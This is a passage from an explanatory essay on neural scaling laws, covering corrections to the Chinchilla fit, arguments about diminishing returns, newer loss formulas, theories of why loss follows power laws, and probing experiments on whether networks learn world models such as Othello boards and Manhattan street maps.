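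The last row shows that the original fit was wrong, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter and its other two methods also supported roughly that ratio. The original margins of error were also suspiciously narrow. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the program that searched for the best fit had stopped too early. Rounding added to the error. The paper gave β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which changes the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

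*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. Correcting the counts made no meaningful difference to the fit, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

Developers of small models now routinely train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875 and points out that Chinchilla's ratio minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a small model because it costs less to run. The refit gives a rough estimate of 0.20 nats for the reducible loss of a model with that size and training length, compared with 0.15 for the best split of the same compute. Most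 of the 0.20 comes from the parameter penalty, so training on still more data would reduce it very little.

### The price of halving the loss

Under Kaplan's formula, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much under Chinchilla's formula and about 50 times under the refit. These two figures aren't comparable with Kaplan's because the reducible loss is only a small part of the total. For the Chinchilla model, the refit gives a total loss of 1.97 nats, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times as much compute removes half of that 0.16, which lowers the total by only 4%.

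Kaplan's formula predicts the larger drop in total loss. The table starts both formulas from 1.97 nats at Chinchilla's compute and uses only the exponent from Kaplan's, because the two teams used different text and tokenizers.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Total loss with Kaplan's exponent and no floor | Total loss under the refit | Reducible loss under the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.157 |
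| 10 | 1.76 | 1.92 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 1.57 | 1.89 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 1.40 | 1.86 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 1.83 | 0.013 |

With Kaplan's exponent, ten times Chinchilla's compute would take the loss below 1.82, the floor in the refit. Yet both formulas came from careful measurements, and they nearly agree at smaller scales. At a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, the total loss in the refit falls with an exponent of about 0.055, close to Kaplan's 0.050. A steep power law plus a constant looks much like a shallow power law without one until the reducible part of the loss becomes small.

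So the outlook depends heavily on the constant E, which is hard to measure. The two Chinchilla fits are based on largely the same experiments, but their values of E differ by 0.12 nats, which is most of the reducible loss that Chinchilla has left according to the refit. If the true E is lower than the fitted value, more remains to be learned than the formula implies, and each halving of the remaining reducible loss takes more compute.

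### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, that people had mistaken a very regular trend for a very good one. The well-known scaling charts have logarithmic axes, which hide how much the resources grow. Ord defined accuracy as one divided by the loss and rearranged Kaplan's formula to show that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely regard a problem as tractable when the compute it requires grows faster than about the third power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, an increase that in most areas of life we would expect to produce a visible improvement. Better algorithms reduce the compute required, but in Ord's view they don't change the unfavourable exponent, much as Hestness found in 2017.

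Ord's arithmetic is right, but his measure of accuracy makes the returns look worse than they are. If the loss has a floor of 1.82 nats, a model at 1.97 can never double its accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues described what happens if a string of random tokens is appended to every passage. Every model's loss rises by the same amount, so improvements become smaller in percentage terms, although the models have learned exactly as much as before. A better measure is the reducible loss, which is the distance from the floor. Even by that measure, returns diminish steeply, since the refit has compute growing as roughly the 5.6th power of the factor by which the reducible loss shrinks.

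A small drop in loss may make a model much more reliable on long tasks. *Metaphors for what scaling may solve*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, compares a language model to a chip factory, where tiny faults at each stage add up. If a task takes 1,000 tokens and the model has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it succeeds 90% of the time, although its loss on those tokens is only 0.0009 nats per token lower. The example assumes that errors are independent and that one wrong token ruins the answer. In practice, models can often correct themselves, and many tokens have several acceptable alternatives.

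Chinchilla is a less artificial example. According to the refit, its loss should be only about 0.03 nats lower than Gopher's. But it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, which was more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Henighan and colleagues saw something similar with image models. As the models grew, their prediction loss levelled off near its floor, but larger models still classified objects better after a little extra training.

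Ord accepted much of this. He wrote that real-world effects might scale far better than the technical measures do, and that an AI able to do half of all human work would justify enormous costs. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which Tremlett and Ord hosted in February 2026, a commenter cited OpenAI's argument that its revenue had roughly tripled each year along with its compute. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the exponent on compute were 0.05 for loss and almost exactly 1 for revenue, and that revenue more likely determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

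He also predicted that adding compute to pretraining would yield fewer useful abilities, even if the scaling laws held, and that the slowdown would become noticeable from 2027. OpenAI's pretraining losses have recently fallen faster, which counts against the idea that pretraining had little room left to improve, but doesn't show how much improvement each unit of compute brings.

Progress per year can be fast even when each unit of compute adds little. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4. Together they increase it tenfold every 1.6 years, even if spending on AI stops growing as a share of the economy. At that pace, the 49-fold increase that halves the reducible loss under the refit would take a little under three years. Ord is right that better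 algorithms leave the exponent unchanged, but they improve the constant threefold every year, which accounts for much of the progress.

### Does the formula still hold?

Recent work supports smooth scaling but finds problems with Chinchilla's formula. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposed a more flexible formula, Farseer, in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. Farseer predicts the losses of larger models more accurately than Chinchilla's formula does, and the best number of tokens per parameter rises with scale instead of staying near 20.

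Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced the problem to the plus sign between Chinchilla's two penalties. Adding them implies that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In their data, increasing model size and data together helped more than the two separate effects would suggest. They therefore raised the sum of the penalties to a power:

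L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives Chinchilla's formula. Any other value lets model size and data interact, as they did in one of Kaplan's formulas. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found the same kind of interaction in a separate set of models, and the new formula gave a better prediction for a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit.

Meta's team, led by Videau, then tested predictions for models larger and trained on more data than any used in fitting. On their own runs, the average error was 5.2% with Chinchilla's formula and 0.7% with theirs. On the runs behind Farseer, where the test models had up to 25 billion parameters, the average errors were 2.5% and 2.3%. An error of 2.5% on a loss of 2 nats is 0.05 nats, about a third of the reducible loss that the refit gives for Chinchilla, so a formula that predicts total loss very well can still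 be poor at predicting how much a model has left to learn. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that predictions from Chinchilla's formula get worse as the gap in compute between the small models and the target grows.

These fits all use models well below the frontier, so they don't establish that any one formula holds for the largest models of 2026. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) adds that at a large enough scale, E makes up nearly all of the loss and every sensible way of dividing the compute gives almost the same result, so the formula offers little guidance for training.

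Many newer models also use a mixture-of-experts architecture. The network contains many smaller subnetworks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have a huge number of parameters but use only some of them at each step, so a single N no longer describes its size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extended Chinchilla's formula with terms for sparsity, which is higher when a token uses a smaller share of the experts. For the largest models, which had been left out of the fit, the predictions were within half a percent of the measured loss, so mixture-of-experts models scale about as predictably as ordinary ones. Greater sparsity also lowered the best achievable loss at every compute budget in the study.

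The numbers also depend on the kind of text. For *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code. Their fit of Chinchilla's formula gave E = 0.219, α = 0.485 and β = 0.298. With these values, halving the reducible loss takes about 43 times the compute, close to the refit's figure for ordinary text. But code needs far more data per parameter. In a test with a larger, fixed compute budget, 150 tokens per parameter gave a lower loss than 20 or 424.

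All three models in that test did better than Chinchilla's formula predicted. The best had a loss of 0.254, compared with a prediction of 0.262. That is an error of 3.4%, or about a quarter of the model's distance from the fitted floor. Farseer's formula was more accurate, and when fitted to the same data it has no floor above zero. Luo and colleagues suggest that there may be no limit to the gains from scaling on code. Models of this size are weak evidence for that, because the two formulas fit the original 117 runs almost equally well, with average errors of 0.8% and 1.0%, and differ mainly outside the range anyone has measured.

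When Luo and colleagues replaced part of the code with ordinary text, the models predicted code better with little compute and worse with a lot. The best mixture in a small experiment may therefore not be the best for a large model. Researchers disagree about how the formulas should account for this. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes one type of law in which the mixture changes only the loss floor, and another in which it also changes how much a model gains from additional data and parameters. The code results support the second type, because under the first the same mixture would be best at every scale.

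## Why does loss follow a power law?

The fitted formulas describe how loss falls with scale, but they don't explain it. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in scale removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, however much the model has already learned. Many learning curves don't follow this pattern. Suppose someone learns the capitals of 195 countries by drawing flashcards at random. After 195 draws, about 37% of the capitals are still unseen on average. After ten times as many draws, less than 0.01% are.

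Loss can follow a power law only if there is more to learn at every scale, over many orders of magnitude, and each new thing learned helps less than the one before. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why this happens. Which one is right matters for the scaling hypothesis, because under some of them loss could follow a power law even if the model learned little about what produced its data.

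### Fitting a surface ever more finely

A language model represents each context as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) suggests that these points lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. Points close together on the surface call for similar predictions. A model with more parameters can divide the surface into smaller patches and fit each one more closely.

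The exponent then follows from geometry. Picture the surface as a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and cut it into N smaller cubes with sides of length s, so that N = s^(−d). If the model fits a linear function within each small cube, its error there is proportional to s². The KL divergence grows as the square of the error, so the reducible loss is proportional to s⁴. The number of cubes a model can fit is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, which gives

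reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving s always divides the reducible loss by 16, but it takes 2^d times as many parameters. That is 16 times as many if the surface has 4 dimensions and about a trillion times if it has 40. On this account, language models improve slowly because text varies in many independent ways.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' final hidden layers, and the estimates closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. They also built a teacher by adding two separate functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The students' exponent depended only on the six-input function, as the theory predicts for a network that can learn the two separately.

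The formula worked much less well for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. This doesn't contradict the theory, which only requires the exponent to be at least 4/d because a function with a simple form can be easier to fit. The measurement is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. But the theory concerns the reducible loss, so the exponent should come from a fit that includes a floor. The Chinchilla refit includes one, and its exponent of 0.348 implies only 11 or 12 dimensions, even further from the measured 90 or more.

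Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. As the training set size D grows, the distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the model has a smaller gap to fill. They called this resolution-limited scaling and contrasted it with variance-limited scaling, in which the loss approaches its limit as 1/D because random fluctuations in the training sample average out. This exponent of 1 is the same whatever the data are like, so *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls such power laws "trivial scaling".

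In experiments with images, Bahri and colleagues found that merging the categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, but using different images or adding noise to them changed the exponents a lot. The exponent seems to depend much more on the inputs than on the categories the model has to predict.

Under this theory, loss can fall without the model understanding much. The theory assumes that the model can find the surface, which may be a considerable achievement. After that, interpolation alone can lower the loss, as the model handles each new case by its resemblance to nearby cases.

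### Learning the largest patterns first

A related theory replaces the surface with a ranked list of patterns. Statisticians can split the variation in a dataset into components and rank them by size. In a collection of photographs, the largest component might be overall brightness, followed by the contrast between sky and ground, with fine textures much lower on the list. The component sizes, from largest to smallest, form the spectrum of the data. Bahri and colleagues connected the two theories by showing that if the data lie on a smooth surface, the spectrum typically follows a power law whose exponent depends on the surface's dimension.

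Suppose the kth component has size k^(−(1+a)). A model that has captured the first n components misses the rest, whose sizes add up to about n^(−a)/a. The power law in component sizes therefore produces a power law in the loss as n grows. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters or training examples, whichever is scarcer, the loss follows a power law in that quantity too.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked this out mathematically for a simple network. Its first layer turns the data into features using fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the second layer. The loss falls as a power law until either parameters or data run short, just as it does in language models. Increasing both in equal proportion gives the best results, which agrees with Chinchilla. When the components of the data are independent and equally large,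 there is no scaling law.

In this model, the loss also stops following a power law once the parameters or training examples outnumber the components in the spectrum of the data's source. Maloney and colleagues knew of no language model that had reached this point, and nobody knows how many components natural text has.

The random first layer extends the power law to more features than the raw data contain. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that such a layer also preserves the exponent of the spectrum, apart from a logarithmic correction, when the data come from a bell-shaped distribution. So loss can follow a power law even in a network that never learns any features.

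A plausible reason text has this kind of spectrum is that subjects divide into narrower subjects at every level. Chemistry includes organic chemistry, which includes polymer chemistry. Suppose every subject splits into ten narrower ones, and each level of detail accounts for 80% as much of the reducible loss as the level above it. Then each time a model learns ten times as many subjects, it removes a fifth of the remaining loss, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.1. If each level accounted for only 1% as much as the one above, even a small model would remove nearly all of the reducible loss.

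### Learning one piece at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn discrete pieces, which they called quanta. A piece might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers, and a model either has it or doesn't. In their account, models learn the most useful pieces first, and how often each piece is needed to predict text follows a power law. This resembles Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one.

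A small example shows how sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose each token depends on exactly one piece, and the share of tokens that depend on the kth most useful piece is proportional to k^(−1.5). The model's loss on a token is 1 nat if it has learned the right piece and 3 nats if it hasn't. Its average loss therefore starts at 3 nats and can fall no lower than 1.

| Pieces learned | Share of tokens that need the latest piece | Average loss (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) |
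|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 2.234 | 1.234 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.472 | 0.472 |
| 100 | 0.038% | 1.153 | 0.153 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012% | 1.048 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004% | 1.015 | 0.015 |

When the model learns the 100th piece, its loss on the tokens that depend on that piece drops at once from 3 nats to 1. But only about one token in 2,600 depends on it, so the average loss falls by less than 0.001 nats. The curve of average loss therefore looks smooth, and learning 100 times as many pieces divides the reducible loss by about 10.

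If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, the number of pieces a model can learn is proportional to N, and the reducible loss in the example falls as N^(−0.5). If the model has to see 100 relevant tokens to learn a piece, it learns the 100th piece after about 260,000 tokens of text and the 1,000th after about 8.3 million. Learning ten times as many pieces takes 32 times as much text, so the loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, as D^(−1/3). In general, if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data is α/(α + 1).

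Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in a real network. They trained small networks on 500 tasks, each of which was to say whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. The frequency of the tasks followed a power law, so some appeared much more often than others. The networks learned each task fairly suddenly, common ones first, but the average loss fell smoothly.

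The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined how well the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, predicted individual tokens. Predictions of some tokens improved abruptly at a particular model size, but most improved in several stages. The researchers suggested that most tokens depend on several pieces, but acknowledged that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation.

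They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters each one would change during training, as a rough sign that the model used the same skill to predict them. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. Ranked by size, the groups shrank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The models' scaling law implied 1.08, but it was fitted without a floor on the loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that adding a floor nearly doubles the scaling exponent, which would raise the expected value to about 1.16. That is closer to 1.24, but the measurement is too rough for the closer match to be much evidence.

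The formula linking the two exponents matches some fits better than others. It implies that loss should always fall more slowly with data than with parameters. In the Chinchilla refit, the parameter exponent is 0.348, so the data exponent should be 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. The formula is closer for the computer code fit in the previous section, where it predicts 0.327 and the fitted value is 0.298.

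If this theory is right, a falling loss means that the model keeps acquiring new knowledge and skills, which is close to what the scaling hypothesis requires. But the mathematics also works if the pieces are isolated facts, such as footballers' birthdays, because it requires only that pieces exist and that some are useful more often than others.

### Using words from further back

The theories so far mostly explain why there is a power law, and have had little success predicting its exponent for language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the exponent for data from two properties of the text. In its theory, more data helps mainly by letting the model use words from further back in the context.

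A word slightly changes the odds of what appears 50 words later. To learn this, a model needs enough text to tell a real connection from a coincidence. Connections between neighbouring words are strong, so a little text is enough, but connections between distant words are weak and take more. The amount of training text therefore limits how far back a model can use earlier words to predict the next one. Cagnetta and colleagues call this limit the prediction horizon, n*.

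The derivation starts with the strength of these connections. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, compare how often the second appears n positions after the first with how often this would happen by chance. The differences form a large table, and its largest singular value (a standard measure of the strongest pattern in a table) gives the strength of the strongest connection at distance n. It falls roughly as

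strength of connection ∝ n^(−β)

A larger β means that connections fade faster with distance. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces differences of about 1/√P, and the model can't detect a connection weaker than that. The horizon is where the two are equal, n^(−β) = P^(−1/2), so

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The next step is to work out how much a longer horizon helps. Let H_n be the entropy floor for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It falls towards a limit, H∞, as n grows:

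H_n − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

A larger γ means that the benefit of additional context runs out sooner. If the model makes nearly perfect use of everything within its horizon, its loss is close to the entropy at n*. Putting n* into the last formula gives the scaling law:

loss − H∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (TinyStories) and on Wikipedia articles (WikiText). They found β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ, because almost every long context appears only once. Instead, they trained models on as much of the text as possible and measured the loss at each context length. Different types of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

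| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (how fast entropy falls with context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (how fast connections fade with distance) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent measured in trained models (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

With the values for TinyStories, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes about 20% of the reducible loss. The table's measured exponents come from the first eight points on each learning curve. When Cagnetta and colleagues used twelve points for TinyStories, the interval for the measured exponent fell to between 0.149 and 0.175. The theory predicts this kind of slowdown when the horizon approaches the longest context the model can read.

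They also ran a more demanding test, of the theory's prediction for how the loss at each context length changes with the amount of text. Multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) should make the curves for all context lengths coincide. The curves did coincide for GPT-2-style models on both datasets. For a model based on Meta's LLaMA, they lined up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the 0.88 measured in the text, which the theory does not explain.

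The predicted exponent, γ/(2β), depends on the assumption that models quickly learn to use the words within their horizon. If they learned slowly, the loss would fall more slowly and the exponent would be smaller. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the assumption requires. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for programs that count short sequences of words, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast.

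This makes the theory more informative about structure than competing theories. A model reaches the predicted exponent only if it has already learned most of how the next word depends on the words within its horizon, including a good deal of grammar. A network with fixed random features would probably not reach that exponent.

But the horizon in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, enough for a sentence or two. The largest language models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at a time. With WikiText's β, 100,000 times as much text would lengthen the horizon about 450-fold, to more than 10,000 tokens. This extrapolation is risky because the connections in WikiText already fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted the learning curves as straight lines on logarithmic axes, without allowing for a floor on the loss,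 which can make an exponent look too small. The theory covers only data, so it doesn't explain how loss falls with parameters.

### Power laws without power-law data

Most of these theories trace the power law in the loss to another power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law without one. They built a network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 random links and generated training text from random walks, which move from point to point by choosing a link at random each time. The text lists the points visited. No point is much more common than the others, and a perfect predictor only has to know which points link to the current one. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law.

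The loss of small Transformers trained on these walks still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fit the results clearly better than exponential curves.

Part of this is unsurprising, because a program that only counted how often each point followed each other point would have a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, the "trivial" kind of scaling. The Transformers improved more slowly than that. But counting doesn't explain why the loss also followed a power law in the number of parameters, and Barkeshli and colleagues leave that question open.

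They then made the training text gradually more like English. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. After that, they used text generated by small Transformers, and finally real web pages.

| Training text | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
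| Output of a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The curve is a power law in every row, so we can't tell from its form whether a model is learning English or a table of random links. The exponents are more informative because they tend to be smaller for richer text, but they don't depend on the text alone. In another set of experiments on web pages, with a different method of setting initial weights and learning rates, the exponent for parameters was about 0.35. The fitted values also changed with the range of model sizes included.

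In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that power laws can also come from the geometry of the model. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, using lists of only a few thousand numbers. It can represent more of these features than it has dimensions by storing them as directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause interference, so when one feature is active, others appear faintly active too.

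Directions packed into an m-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of about 1/m. Doubling the network's width therefore halves the interference and the resulting loss. Liu and colleagues found this 1/m law in a toy model that only had to store and recover features. It held for many distributions of feature frequencies, except when a few features were far more common than the rest. When they discouraged superposition, the model kept only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the theory of quanta.

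Real models seem to behave like the version with superposition. In four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m, and the reducible loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91. The exponent for the Chinchilla models was 0.88. This is good evidence that interference contributes to the loss. But the toy model has no layers that process text, and the theory doesn't cover scaling with data. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have tended to add layers instead of width.

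### Is a power law a sign of intelligence?

These results support a sceptical argument about scaling. The network of Maloney and colleagues, whose random features never learn anything, would produce a power law even on meaningless data with the same spectrum as natural text. A larger network would predict the data better, following the power law, but nobody would call the result intelligent. Whatever makes language models capable must therefore come from something in text besides its spectrum, and a power law doesn't show that a model has learned it.

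The shape of the loss curve does not by itself identify its cause, because at least five quite different mechanisms produce nearly the same shape, and several may operate at once. Choosing the data differently can also change the shape. Maloney and colleagues cite work in which clever pruning of the training set turned a power law into a much faster exponential decline.

Language models appear to learn more than the spectrum. The theory that comes closest to predicting a real exponent for language assumes that the model learns short-range structure quickly, and the models in those experiments passed a direct test of that assumption.

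The height of the loss curve also gives information that its slope doesn't. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated an entropy of 5.40 nats per token for their bigram text, which is roughly the lowest loss any model could reach on English by looking only at the previous token. Their fitted loss floor for the web pages themselves was 3.18. A model with a loss well below 5.40 on those pages must be using more than the previous token.

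The same reasoning could rule out other simple strategies if someone can calculate the best loss each could achieve. Nobody can do that for natural text when the strategy is as complicated as keeping track of a story or working through a proof. The shape of the curve is still useful for forecasting loss, and an unexpected bend may mean that a model has too few parameters or too little data. To find out what a model has learned, researchers have to look inside it, ideally after training it on data whose structure they know.

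## Do good predictors learn the structure behind their data?

Nobody has a full description of what produces human text, so researchers who want to check what a network has learned against the truth choose a small world with known rules, such as a board game or a street map. They train a network to predict sequences from that world, then search the network for the world's rules and current state.

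### A network that tracks a board game

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to track every disc, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of squares, such as "C5, D6", without the rules or any hint that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that start with one of the four possible opening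 moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board using a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the world from a network's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a sequence). This probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

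To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to a different colour, then ran the rest of the network's computation. Judged against the altered board, the network's list of legal moves had an average of 0.12 errors with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The method worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06, so the network wasn't just recalling what usually follows a familiar position.

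In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found the board layout in all seven, with up to 99% accuracy, and the models represented it in similar ways.

### What a probe can prove

Li and colleagues had tried a simpler, linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations. It was wrong about at least 20% of squares, so they concluded that the network stored the board in some more complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found instead that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe looking for black and white can't make that switch. When Nanda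 and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty", it was right about 99.6% of squares. They could also change a disc's owner by adding a vector to the activations, which worked as well as the earlier, more elaborate edits.

A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing. A successful one can mislead too, because a powerful probe might compute the answer from traces of the input that even an untrained network retains. Comparing against an untrained network and keeping the probe simple both guard against this. But a probe only finds a correlation. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the predictions change to match.

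Even when an edit succeeds, the network may also rely on other methods. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT increasingly often computes the legal moves before the layer where the complete board appears. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Edits to the board still changed the predictions correctly at this stage, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

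### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly. Most text leaves a reader less certain, so a good predictor has to track how likely each possibility is. These probabilities are its belief state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. The process is a hidden Markov model, so it moves between states an observer can't see and produces a token at each step. An observer who starts reading at an arbitrary point gives each of the three steps a probability of one third. If the first digit is 0, it came from either the "0" step, which always produces a 0, or the random step, which does so half the time. The odds are then two to one that it came from the "0" step and that the "1" step is next.

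| Digits seen | Belief that the next step is "0", "1" or random | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

After both "01" and "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in one case and usually 1 in the other. A network that kept only the odds for the next digit would lose information it needs one step later. Training on the next token alone can therefore teach a network about the more distant future.

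Shai and colleagues trained a small Transformer on a different process with three hidden states. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process an ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the fractal no longer appeared.

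In another process, many different beliefs implied the same odds for the next token, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and differences in next-token odds much less closely (R² = 0.31). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, an older design, contain the same geometry.

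In both processes, networks with a lower loss had more accurate belief states. This is about the most direct support for the claim that loss falls because a network learns structure. But the processes had at most five hidden states and three different tokens, and Shai and colleagues didn't edit the belief states to check that the network used them. An exact belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than any network has, so a model could store only a compressed version. Nobody can calculate the exact state to compare it with.

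### Legal turns on an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got much less encouraging results from networks trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as "N" or "SW". Some networks trained on the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Others trained on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, or on random walks through the city.

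The networks did well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why legal predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can do this without any information about the board because very different positions usually allow the same next move. A model must have recovered the rules if its predictions about what is legal are always exactly right, but it may be far from recovering them if its predictions are only nearly always right.

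They therefore devised two tests that look several moves ahead. In the compression test, two routes headed for the same destination pass through the same intersection, and a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations from there. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different situations, and the network should identify sequences of turns that are legal in one but not in the other.

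| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes when detours replaced 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 51% |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

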